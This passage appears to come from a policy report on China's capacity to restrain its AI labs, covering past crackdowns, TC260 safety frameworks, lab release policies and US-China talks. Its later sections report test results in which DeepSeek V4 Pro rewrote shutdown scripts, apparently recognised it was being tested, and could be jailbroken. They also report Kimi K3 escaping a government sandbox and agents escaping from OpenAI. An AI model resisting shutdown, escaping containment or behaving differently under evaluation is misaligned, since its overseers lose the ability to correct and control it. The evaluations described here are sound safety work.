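*The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the economic losses by comparing cities with more and fewer school-age children, since the ban hit harder where there were more pupils. The estimated losses were over three million job openings in four months and at least 11 billion yuan in value-added tax in 18 months. Arts and sports schools, which the government had encouraged, also shrank, partly because their owners often ran academic tutoring businesses too.

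The ban was much more effective at closing companies than at reducing tutoring. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy*, combined a household survey with a measure of how strictly each city enforced the policy. They found that the policy made children more likely to have private tutoring, mostly because parents switched to individual lessons. Liu and colleagues explain that parents turned to the kinds of tutoring that officials found hardest to police. Families also spent more, but the poorest quarter of households couldn't buy more lessons, and their children's results got worse.

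A ban on a type of AI model could fail in a similar way if labs closed the public service and continued the work internally. A frontier training run is harder to hide than a maths lesson in someone's living room, because it uses thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. But officials would have to inspect data centres to find one, whereas under the rules for public AI services they mostly examine finished products.

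The limits on video games more closely resemble China's regulation of chatbots, because games also need official approval before release. On 30 August 2021 the publishing regulator told companies to let under-18s play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. The rule took effect two days later. Companies could comply so quickly because players already had to register under their real names. Tencent said that minors accounted for 0.7% of playing time on its Chinese games that September, down from 6.4% a year earlier, though that figure would not include children using a grandparent's account.

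The same regulator also approved no new games between late July 2021 and April 2022. Officials held back a whole industry's products for more than eight months without a new law, by not issuing licences. The CAC's approval backlog had a similar effect on chatbots in 2023, though neither stopped companies from developing their next product.

### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at chosen points. He said he wanted to make them resistant to HIV. Within days the science ministry ordered the people involved to stop their scientific work. His university dismissed him in January 2019, and that December a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally.

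Chinese guidelines had already prohibited such experiments but set no criminal penalty. Since March 2021, implanting gene-edited embryos in a person has carried a sentence of up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. The ban is restraint in the full sense, because the state forbade a use of research on account of the harm it could do. It also shows that Chinese leaders will sometimes restrict a science even when they want the country to excel in it.

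China lost little by banning embryo editing, however, because no large company depended on it and scientists around the world had condemned the experiment. A small team had also been able to conceal the work, and officials acted only after the children had been born, when no punishment could undo it.

### Tolerance, crackdown and retreat

*Agility Over Stability* (2022), by the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, offers the best-known explanation of why Beijing so often acts late and then harshly. Zhang argues that the top leaders have enormous power but lack specialist knowledge, so they leave most decisions to regulators. Regulators avoid getting in the way of industries the leaders are promoting. Companies lobby the leaders and play agencies off against each other, while censorship muffles complaints from customers and workers. Bad news therefore reaches the leaders slowly.

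Eventually a problem becomes too serious to ignore. Zhang argues that Ma's speech offended so many senior officials that regulators could no longer keep the matter of Ant from the leadership. Once the leaders demand action, every agency wants to show that it is responding. Each also has a chance to expand its powers, and the courts rarely stop it from going too far. Zhang sees the same pattern in China's response to Covid-19, in which Wuhan officials suppressed doctors' warnings for weeks before the country locked down.

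Beijing retreats when the damage threatens growth, which the leadership also needs. The crackdown cost technology companies more than $1 trillion in market value, according to The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, a republished interview with Zhang from the opinion publisher Project Syndicate. The official tone changed in 2022, according to ChinaFile's *Is Beijing Changing Tack on Big Tech?* (2022). In March officials called for "standardized, transparent, and predictable" regulation, in April the Politburo promised to support the internet economy, and in May Vice Premier Liu He spoke in support of platform companies.

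Large Covid lockdowns were hurting the economy at the same time, so it is hard to know how much of the retreat was a response to the economic damage from the crackdown itself. The retreat was also uneven. Didi was fined two months after Liu's speech, and Taipei Times did not report that officials had relaxed enforcement against tutoring companies until late 2024. There was no retreat on gene editing, where the law became stricter. Zhang's cycle seems to fit best where a ban is expensive. If so, a costly halt to AI development might not last, even if the labs obeyed it immediately.

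Experts are unsure whether AI will go through the same cycle. In a review of *High Wire*, Zhang's 2024 book on the subject, Yeo says a key question for future research is what conditions would lead China to shift to stricter AI rules. Yeo also doubts Zhang's suggestion that American caution about regulating AI will discourage China from regulating it aggressively, citing the CAC's tight control of online content and its use of golden shares.

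Officials let internet platforms grow for years before regulating them seriously, but they began writing rules for chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release. The CAC knows the leading labs well, but its information is mostly about content, so news of a dangerous capability could still travel as slowly as news of Didi's data practices did.

### What carries over to AI labs

The precedents are strong evidence that Beijing could close a lab's public service, block its share sale or freeze new releases within days. DeepSeek and Moonshot are no more powerful than Alibaba was in 2020, and Zhang notes that Alibaba thanked regulators after they fined it almost $2.8 billion. The cases also suggest that rivalry among agencies matters less once the top leaders have decided. Before that, rivalry can delay the decision by keeping the leaders uninformed.

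Detection is a bigger problem, because most of the activities Beijing stopped were easy to see:

| Case | Officials' main concern | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | Financial risk | Shares can't trade without the exchange |
| Didi | Data security | App stores and users can see whether sign-ups continue |
| Tutoring companies | Pressure on families | Parents and local officials can see open classrooms |
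| Games for minors | Time spent playing | Companies' login records show it |
| Gene-edited babies | Harm from research | Someone involved has to reveal it |

A chatbot launch resembles the first four cases. A model that only a lab's own researchers use is more like the fifth.

Zhang's account also depends on warning signs that AI might not provide. Drivers, shopkeepers and delivery workers suffered from the platforms' conduct for years, and some eventually made themselves heard despite censorship. But a lab that tests a dangerous model carelessly may harm nobody until something goes badly wrong. Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that Beijing would probably respond decisively to a clear AI danger, but that by the time top policymakers saw the full harm, it could be too late to reverse it.

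Beijing's motives differ even more. When Didi lost a fifth of the market, the riders presumably went to other Chinese companies. No foreign government gained a strategic lead from fewer maths lessons or a delayed share sale. A long pause by Chinese AI labs could give American labs such a lead, and officials would know this when deciding.

The crackdown may even have helped the AI labs. Zhang told Project Syndicate that the crackdown let the state steer investment away from consumer internet companies and towards "hard tech". In most of the earlier cases, Beijing restrained businesses it valued less than it now values AI, so they are poor evidence that it would be willing to restrain AI labs.

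### Has the cost made officials reluctant?

Officials appear to have learned from the damage. The CAC softened its generative AI rules in 2023, when the economy was weak and investors were still wary. That December, the publishing regulator proposed limits on spending in online games. Tencent and NetEase lost roughly $80 billion in market value in a day, and within about a month the draft had disappeared from the regulator's website.

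Officials have also changed how they intervene. In Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State*, recorded in 2026, Zhang and the management scholar Alex Yang compare the Chinese state to a company like Apple, which sets the rules of a marketplace and lets other firms compete in it. They think the state regulates generative AI lightly. Caixin (2026) describes a list of 49 practices forbidden to internet platforms as part of the campaign against price wars. Officials tried out the list on the hotel and restaurant industries. Companies and investors can plan around a published list much more easily than around the sudden orders of 2021.

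But Beijing's reluctance to repeat a campaign has not stopped it from confronting individual companies. Chen (2026), in *‘Not a crackdown’*, reports that by June 2026 regulators were again summoning firms and naming offenders, and that at least four regulatory announcements came on a single day. The economist Zhu Tian told Chen that this was not a crackdown, though he found the renewed worries understandable. Beijing had also cancelled the Manus sale that April, and the CAC began questioning DeepSeek and Moonshot in September.

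Beijing might be able to tolerate the financial cost of halting the specialist labs. DeepSeek's November valuation and Z.ai's July market value total about $157 billion, less than a sixth of what the earlier crackdown wiped out. But halting every frontier lab would also hit Alibaba and Tencent, and could frighten investors well beyond AI.

Chinese officials are probably much more willing to stop one AI lab than all of them. Stopping one would be enough to punish a company for breaking the rules but would do little to slow the race, because the other labs could hire its researchers and take its customers, as Didi's competitors did while it couldn't sign up new riders.

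## Rules and company practice on dangerous capabilities

Beijing hasn't publicly stopped any lab from training or releasing a model because the model was too dangerous. The closest known case is probably the July 2026 campaign against problem AI applications, in which MiniMax had to add safeguards against generating malicious code. But officials have been writing about dangerous AI since at least 2024, and in the second half of 2026 three leading labs delayed a release, weakened a model or set conditions on future releases.

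### The TC260 frameworks

TC260, the committee behind the CAC's content tests, also publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework, first released in September 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the framework a toolbox rather than hard law. TC260 sorted risks into those inherent in the technology (such as biased training data), those that arise from its use, and indirect effects on society. The second group included helping malicious people obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons. The third ranged from job losses to an AI that escapes human control.

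According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, TC260 wrote that it couldn't rule out future AI obtaining outside resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. It didn't call this likely.

The second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, added more than 30 measures for research, deployment, operation and use. Under these measures, for example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model and should consider kill switches. TC260 also introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary for European standards bodies. The new version revised the loss-of-control scenario to include a sudden, unexpectedly large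 leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later connected this principle to threats to human survival.

TC260 published a third version in September 2026, shortly before Xi met President Trump, as Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported. Concordia AI is a safety research and consulting organisation with an office in Beijing, and the newsletter is one of the best English-language sources on the subject.

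These frameworks aren't binding, so the CAC can't fine a lab for failing to build a kill switch. They are still better evidence of official thinking than a speech, because many of the people who would help write a binding rule also helped write the frameworks. Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists influential technical organisations close to the government among the contributors to the second version, along with Alibaba and Huawei, and says the document may become a basis for future policy. The labs therefore probably know what officials are considering and have a chance to soften it.

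### What officials have asked for since

Outside the frameworks, official documents mention dangerous capabilities only occasionally. In September 2025 TC260 issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Under the guidelines, a company should classify an incident into one of four levels of severity, contain it (for instance, by suspending the service) and notify regulators if it is significant. The most serious level includes misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. The guidelines refer briefly to AI-driven cyberattacks but don't mention loss of control, so a lab whose model copied itself onto an outside server would have to decide for itself how to classify the incident.

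The CAC came closer to addressing dangerous capabilities in May 2026, when it and its partners issued joint guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines also name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The term probably covers an agent that deletes a company's files as well as one that resists shutdown, and the first is much more common.

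In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry invited companies and experts to help build an AI safety benchmark, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and cover 31 risks in five categories. TC260's content standard also has 31 risks in five groups, so the ministry may be reusing that list. If so, the benchmark would test whether users can get round a model's safeguards but not whether the model has dangerous capabilities.

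Concordia AI reported that in September 2026 the CAC warned about loss of control and about the combination of AI and biology. The warning went beyond the risks that the CAC tests for when it registers a chatbot, but it doesn't oblige labs to do anything.

The CAC treated AI companions very differently, proposing rules in December 2025, issuing the final version in April 2026 and enforcing it from 15 July. Platforms whose companion chatbots have more than 100,000 monthly users must now submit a security assessment. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from an Australian security think tank, reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down their features for creating companion chatbots before the deadline, and that the CAC's Shanghai branch closed 14,000 such chatbots.

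Officials went from a draft to enforcement in about seven months, and three of China's largest technology companies gave up a popular product. TC260's frameworks have included loss of control for more than two years, but nothing similar has followed. A lack of capacity does not easily explain the difference. Officials may consider emotional dependence on chatbots a present harm and loss of control a distant one. The state-affiliated think tank cited in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reasoned similarly, ranking loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon.

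### Training and internal use

No published Chinese rule appears to set a capability level at which a lab must stop training a model, or to limit how a lab may use a dangerous model internally. The registration and export rules do neither. According to Concordia AI, the 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law created no new obligations for developers, and TC260's emergency guidelines are aimed at service providers.

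Chinese experts read the law the same way. In *Science*, the lead drafters of two model AI laws and industry colleagues, including employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, wrote that China regulates providers of AI services but exempts scientific research and the open release of models. They regarded this as good for innovation, but they also mentioned "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models and suggested more caution with frontier models.

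China's ethics review rules cover AI research but don't limit capability. Trial measures in force since December 2023 require organisations doing ethically sensitive AI research to set up an ethics committee. A lab's own committee conducts the first review, and certain projects, such as highly autonomous decision systems for use where safety or health is at risk, need a second review by outside experts.

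Officials may also have given private instructions, as they did about travel, so a lab could have been warned about a training run even without a published rule. Still, officials would have to know about the run in advance, and none of the registration systems requires a lab to tell them.

The gap matters most for loss of control, because a model could deceive its developers or sabotage its successor months before anyone outside the lab knew the model existed.

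### The commitments of 2024

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments. An industry alliance with close ties to the industry ministry organised them, so the state was encouraging companies to sign. Companies could sign without changing their model release schedules, and no agency would punish them for breaking their word.

The signatures are therefore weak evidence of restraint. In the two-lab example, a promise to be careful doesn't change what either lab gains by going fast. Commitments like these could still help by giving a lab's safety staff something to cite when they argue with their managers. Later steps by individual labs are better evidence because they changed, or could change, what the labs released.

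### Z.ai waits two weeks

EconoTimes, citing the US standards institute NIST, reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. The weights had been public for about seven weeks when export registration began, although some October headlines made them look new.

Z.ai had a reason to be careful, because GLM-5.3 had become good at hacking faster than the company expected late in training. Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. In a separate test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview did so in 6%. CAISI combined several benchmarks and placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier, ahead of every other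 open-weight model it had evaluated.

Mythos and GLM-5.3 had similar scores on these tests. Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected organisations, while Z.ai let anyone download GLM-5.3 after a fortnight.

Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote in a post quoted by Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and the flaws already found included some in the Linux kernel. Hugging Face's experience in July gives the argument some support. The model-sharing site used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents after American models with stricter safeguards had declined to help.

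The two-week delay showed only a little restraint. Two weeks is enough for a well-run company to fix a few urgent flaws, but very little time for a hospital that updates its software once a year. Z.ai also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

There is no sign that officials required the delay. MOFCOM had consulted Z.ai that summer about limiting foreign downloads, so the company knew the subject was sensitive and may have wanted to look responsible before officials settled the rules. Officials had no published procedure for inspecting the model during the delay.

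### Moonshot removes hacking data

Moonshot made a more substantial change in October. Before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks and cyber defence from both the training data and the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. It kept general programming material. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's internal benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the changes.

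The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, which could matter a lot in a long attack. If an attack needed five independent steps in a row, each as hard as a typical benchmark task, the unfiltered model would complete it about 61% of the time and the filtered one about 35%. But an attacker can usually try again. K3.1 Pro also still did better than its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability but did not reverse it.

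Removing training data also suits open-weight models better than training them to refuse. Someone who downloads a model that has learned how to attack a network can retrain it to stop refusing to help. If the model never learned the techniques, that person has to teach it, which takes data, skill and computing power. The defence is imperfect because a strong programming model can work out a good deal about hacking from general knowledge.

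Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is an easy promise for a lab that trails the best American models by months, because it would rarely be able to break it. Moonshot's actions went further than the promise, since K3 was already well below the leading models at hacking when British and American government testers examined it.

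Moonshot announced the change about a week after MOFCOM published its draft export controls, which cover hacking tools. But it must have decided on the change before the draft came out, because a lab has to filter training data before it trains the model. Moonshot may have anticipated the rules or feared being blamed for a serious attack. Government buyers and banks might also prefer a model with less hacking ability. State pressure probably contributed, but no known rule required the change.

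### DeepSeek's policy appears and disappears

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy for managing systemic risks. The company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights and, for the first time, described when it wouldn't publish them. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to 赵 (2026), *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, DeepSeek defines loss of control as humans no longer being able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes models that copy themselves, deceive people, seek power, or build and improve other AI systems on their own.

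DeepSeek compares a new model with other companies' models in each area separately, then places it in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Ability in that area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
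| L3 | At or above the frontier | A documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, plus the committee's approval |

DeepSeek takes its red lines, the levels of danger a model must not reach, from a framework by Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. If it plans to publish a model, it also tests the model with its own website's filters turned off. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that for an L2 model, DeepSeek must also consider a staged release and prefer safeguards that still work after publication.

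DeepSeek asks what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. If they don't, DeepSeek says it won't release the model. This test is much more demanding than anything the Cyberspace Administration of China or the Ministry of Commerce asks for.

The tiers have a weakness because they depend on what other labs have already published. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test, the best closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek has a new model that scores 65. The new model is in L2, so the committee has to approve it. But if Moonshot first releases an open-weight model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, even though it is just as dangerous.

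As DeepSeek could reasonably reply, publishing any single weaker model adds little risk once a stronger one is available. But if every lab used the same rule, the most permissive lab would set the standard, and the others could follow it without asking whether the new level was safe. The strictest tier would also rarely apply while Chinese models trail American ones, unless a model was unusually good in one area.

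The policy also limits the release of models, not their development, so DeepSeek could still use a model internally after declining to release it. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, notes that OpenAI had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards and that Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January. Accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention no comparable pause. 刘 also doubts whether companies will follow their own safety rules when these conflict with commercial interests.

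The committee that would enforce the policy has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) adds that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. Most of the people deciding whether to withhold a model would therefore work for the company that wants to release it. The 2023 ethics measures also require at least seven committee members, so DeepSeek may have set up the committee partly to comply with them. If so, the committee would be the clearest sign of state influence on the policy. No known rule required DeepSeek to create the tiers or to withhold a model.

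*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026) reported that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website by 4 December, but gave no reason. DeepSeek may have posted it too early, wanted to change it after people asked whether the company was abandoning open weights, or heard an objection from officials. The document was only a public summary, so the internal policy could still be in force. But the promise is less useful now that outsiders can't look it up, and DeepSeek could more easily change the conditions without anyone noticing.

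### What outside testers found

DeepSeek commissioned an outside evaluation of its V4 Pro model before it posted the policy. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with an April version of V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Concordia AI ran standard benchmarks and deliberate attacks, with and without DeepSeek's outer layer of safeguards. DeepSeek paid a fee agreed in advance and had no right to review or veto the findings.

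The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest open-weight models in all five areas tested. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It exceeded human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might help people with less training do tasks such as fixing a failed laboratory procedure. Its ability to copy or improve itself was limited.

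Its behaviour was more worrying. In tests, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. When attackers adapted their prompts to get round its safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. People who download the weights run the model without these guardrails.

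Concordia AI advises caution about the shutdown result, because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. It might have treated the scenario as a game, or behaved better than it would have in real use, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 40%. Concordia AI also worked only through an API, so it couldn't test retrained weights.

These results show a gap in DeepSeek's policy. A model that is weaker than the best open-weight models in every area is in L1, so this one would need neither a red-line analysis nor the committee's approval, even though it resisted shutdown in two of five relevant cases. The tiers are based on ability, but the problem here was the model's tendency to use an ability it had. An ordinary assessment might still catch this.

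The evaluation also came too late to affect the release. The model appears to date from 13 August, judging by its version number, and Concordia AI published its results in late November. A test this late can still help the lab improve its next model and inform customers. For testing to work as restraint, a lab would need to have it done before release and be prepared to act on a bad result.

The UK AI Security Institute found similarly weak safeguards in an earlier version, V4 Pro. It reported in July that users could get past the model's refusals of hacking tasks with "a small number of repeat attempts", according to ASPI. The institute estimated that V4 Pro was about five months behind the leading closed models at hacking and GLM-5.2 about four months behind, down from a gap of six to ten months the year before. In simulated attacks on whole networks, which take many more steps, the lag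 was closer to seven months.

Kimi K3 was still awaiting testing at that point. The Straits Times reports that in August it bypassed the British institute's sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems. K3 wasn't among the best models at hacking, so a model doesn't have to be among the most capable to escape its test environment. The institute is a government laboratory whose staff were looking for such behaviour, and an ordinary company running the same weights would probably be less likely to notice it.

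Concordia AI also runs a platform that tracks misuse and loss-of-control risks across many frontier models. In May 2026, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August, weeks after launching a new version of the platform, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes in the tests could explain some of that rise. The May result is consistent with official rules, which give developers many more reasons to work on refusals than on shutdown.

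### How close are binding rules?

China has no general AI law. Scholars have written several drafts, and in August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation. Such research can take years, and the government has so far preferred to add AI clauses to existing laws.

Xi's recent remarks are one reason to think binding rules are near. In July he referred publicly to loss of control over AI, his first known mention of that risk, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. Agencies pay close attention to such remarks. The CAC and TC260 already have much of the text they would need, and TC260's technical documents have become standards before. Its 2024 requirements for chatbots led to a national standard within 21 months, and the rules on AI companions took even less time.

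The labs have also made regulation easier, because a regulator could require all of them to adopt a measure that one already uses, such as DeepSeek's tiers, Moonshot's filtered data or Z.ai's delay. A lab that has paid for safety tests might welcome such a rule, because its competitors would then have to pay too. Officials could also restrict the weights of frontier models without contradicting Xi's praise for openness. ASPI notes that the slogan he used dates from the 2017 AI plan and covers the sharing of research and technology in general.

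The opposing view is that the frameworks are a substitute for binding rules rather than a first draft of them, because officials have had several chances to write such rules and haven't taken them. They could have put duties into the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, or made MOFCOM's licence for open releases depend on a safety test in 2026. Geopolitechs argues that the CAC uses TC260's annual framework to keep its influence without issuing new hard law, and that lively academic debates have had little effect on policy.

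It is also unclear what the leadership means by losing control of AI. DigiChina cautions that neither Xi's speech nor other policy signals clearly show concern about AI systems with their own aims, which is what safety researchers usually mean by the phrase. If officials are mostly worried about cyberattacks and unstable agents, they could respond by improving network security without limiting training runs.

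The two cases partly concern different rules. A requirement to test for hacking ability before a public launch seems more likely than not by the end of 2027, because it would extend a procedure the CAC already runs and would protect Chinese banks and power companies as well as foreigners. A similar requirement before publishing weights is less likely, perhaps one chance in three, because it would slow the spread of Chinese models, which officials want to encourage. A binding limit on training or internal use seems unlikely in that period, maybe one chance in 20, unless a serious accident changes the leadership's mind. It would need a new system for monitoring data centres and would burden the labs far more than a two-week wait would.

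## How rivalry with the United States shapes what Beijing permits

A Chinese limit on training would bind only Chinese labs, while American labs carried on. This gives Beijing a reason to wait and supports a common claim that the real contest in AI is between the two governments. President Trump seems to share that view. In September 2026 he played down calls to slow AI development, said the United States was ahead of China and added that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

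If the governments are the main competitors, Beijing's rules should change when Washington acts. They have often done so, but American pressure hasn't always made them stricter.

### Chips, models and accusations

Pressure over chips has made Beijing wary of American hardware even when it is available. Around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the US Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, according to a Reuters report cited in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). A full allowance would provide almost four times the computing power that DeepSeek reportedly had that spring.

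Chinese companies have ordered few of these American chips. Trump said in May that China hadn't approved the purchases because "they want to develop their own". Fudan University blames the American terms. Besides the revenue share, these require the chips to pass through the United States for testing, where Chinese officials fear someone could tamper with them. Both explanations are probably right. Chinese chips already made up more than 41% of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025, and an untrustworthy foreign supply is a good reason to raise that share. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times expect further American limits to also push firms toward Chinese chips. Meanwhile, Beijing's caution has probably left some labs with less computing power than they could legally have bought.

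In June 2026 Washington began restricting models as well. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Three days later the US government issued an export-control order restricting foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use (MacCarthy and Schonander, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials worried that foreign adversaries and criminals could get round the model's safeguards.

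MOFCOM began asking Chinese labs about limits on foreign access to their models that same month. Nobody involved has publicly connected the two events, and the ministry may have planned its talks earlier. But the rules it proposed in October differ greatly from the American order, since they do not restrict API access and they automatically license new open releases.

The American order may help explain this leniency. Asia Society suggests that the order pushed companies and governments around the world to consider Chinese open models, which Washington can't switch off. If so, each such American restriction makes open weights more valuable to China, which would then lose more by limiting them.

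Washington's order got one of the world's strongest models off the market within three days of its release. Beijing has not publicly done the same to any Chinese lab, so the order also casts some doubt on the idea that an authoritarian government is better placed to stop a model.

Accusations of copying have had a narrower effect. Before the May summit, the White House alleged in a memorandum that actors based mostly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. In September the FBI and two other American agencies issued a joint warning about the practice. MOFCOM called the claims groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Yet an American accusation did lead to action in China when Anthropic's report prompted the CAC's inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot, though that inquiry addressed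 Beijing's own grievance, the loss of Chinese data.

### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments have announced several agreements on AI since 2024, none of which limits how either country develops it:

| Date and place | What they announced |
|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | First official talks on AI |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
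| May 2026, Beijing | A new intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| September 2026, Washington | A further exchange in November and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | By the American account, human involvement in major military decisions |

The Geneva talks had no second round after Trump returned to office. MacCarthy and Schonander say this was because the Americans sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society instead describes both delegations as generalists from diplomatic and security offices. On either account, neither government sent an agency with both the expertise to judge a frontier model and the authority to act on that judgment.

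The new dialogue began with a fairly modest aim. After the Beijing summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold talks.

Bessent's aim is hard to reconcile with China's policy on open weights, because a criminal group or other non-state actor can download a published Chinese model as easily as a university can. MacCarthy and Schonander nevertheless advise Washington not to use the talks to press China on open models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. They would prefer that the two sides work on making open models more secure. This advice is sensible for keeping the talks going, but it postpones the issue on which a Chinese decision would matter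 most to everyone else.

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that negotiators had discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. At the end of the visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But the Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses the term AI.

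In October the state-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian, citing a person involved in the negotiations, described what China wanted from the next round of AI talks with the United States, due in November. According to its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the two sides first need to agree on what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control. They also need to settle which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail, and what happens if one side doesn't report. The account calls for China to participate fully in AI discussions and for other countries to have more of a say.

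China hasn't answered some of these questions at home. Beijing can't warn Washington about an incident that a lab never reported to Beijing. Under TC260's emergency guidelines, a lab whose unreleased model escaped its test environment would have no clear duty to tell anyone. A working channel would therefore need a new reporting rule inside China. The talks may be most likely to tighten Chinese rules in this way, because reporting an accident burdens a lab much less than delaying a model.

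Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plans contained no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, nobody had publicly said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

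Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement both as covering "any military decisions" and as covering only "major" military actions. The narrower version would seem to let an AI system act alone in a small skirmish.

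The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention a military agreement. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The agreement may still be real, since Chinese summaries leave a lot out. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

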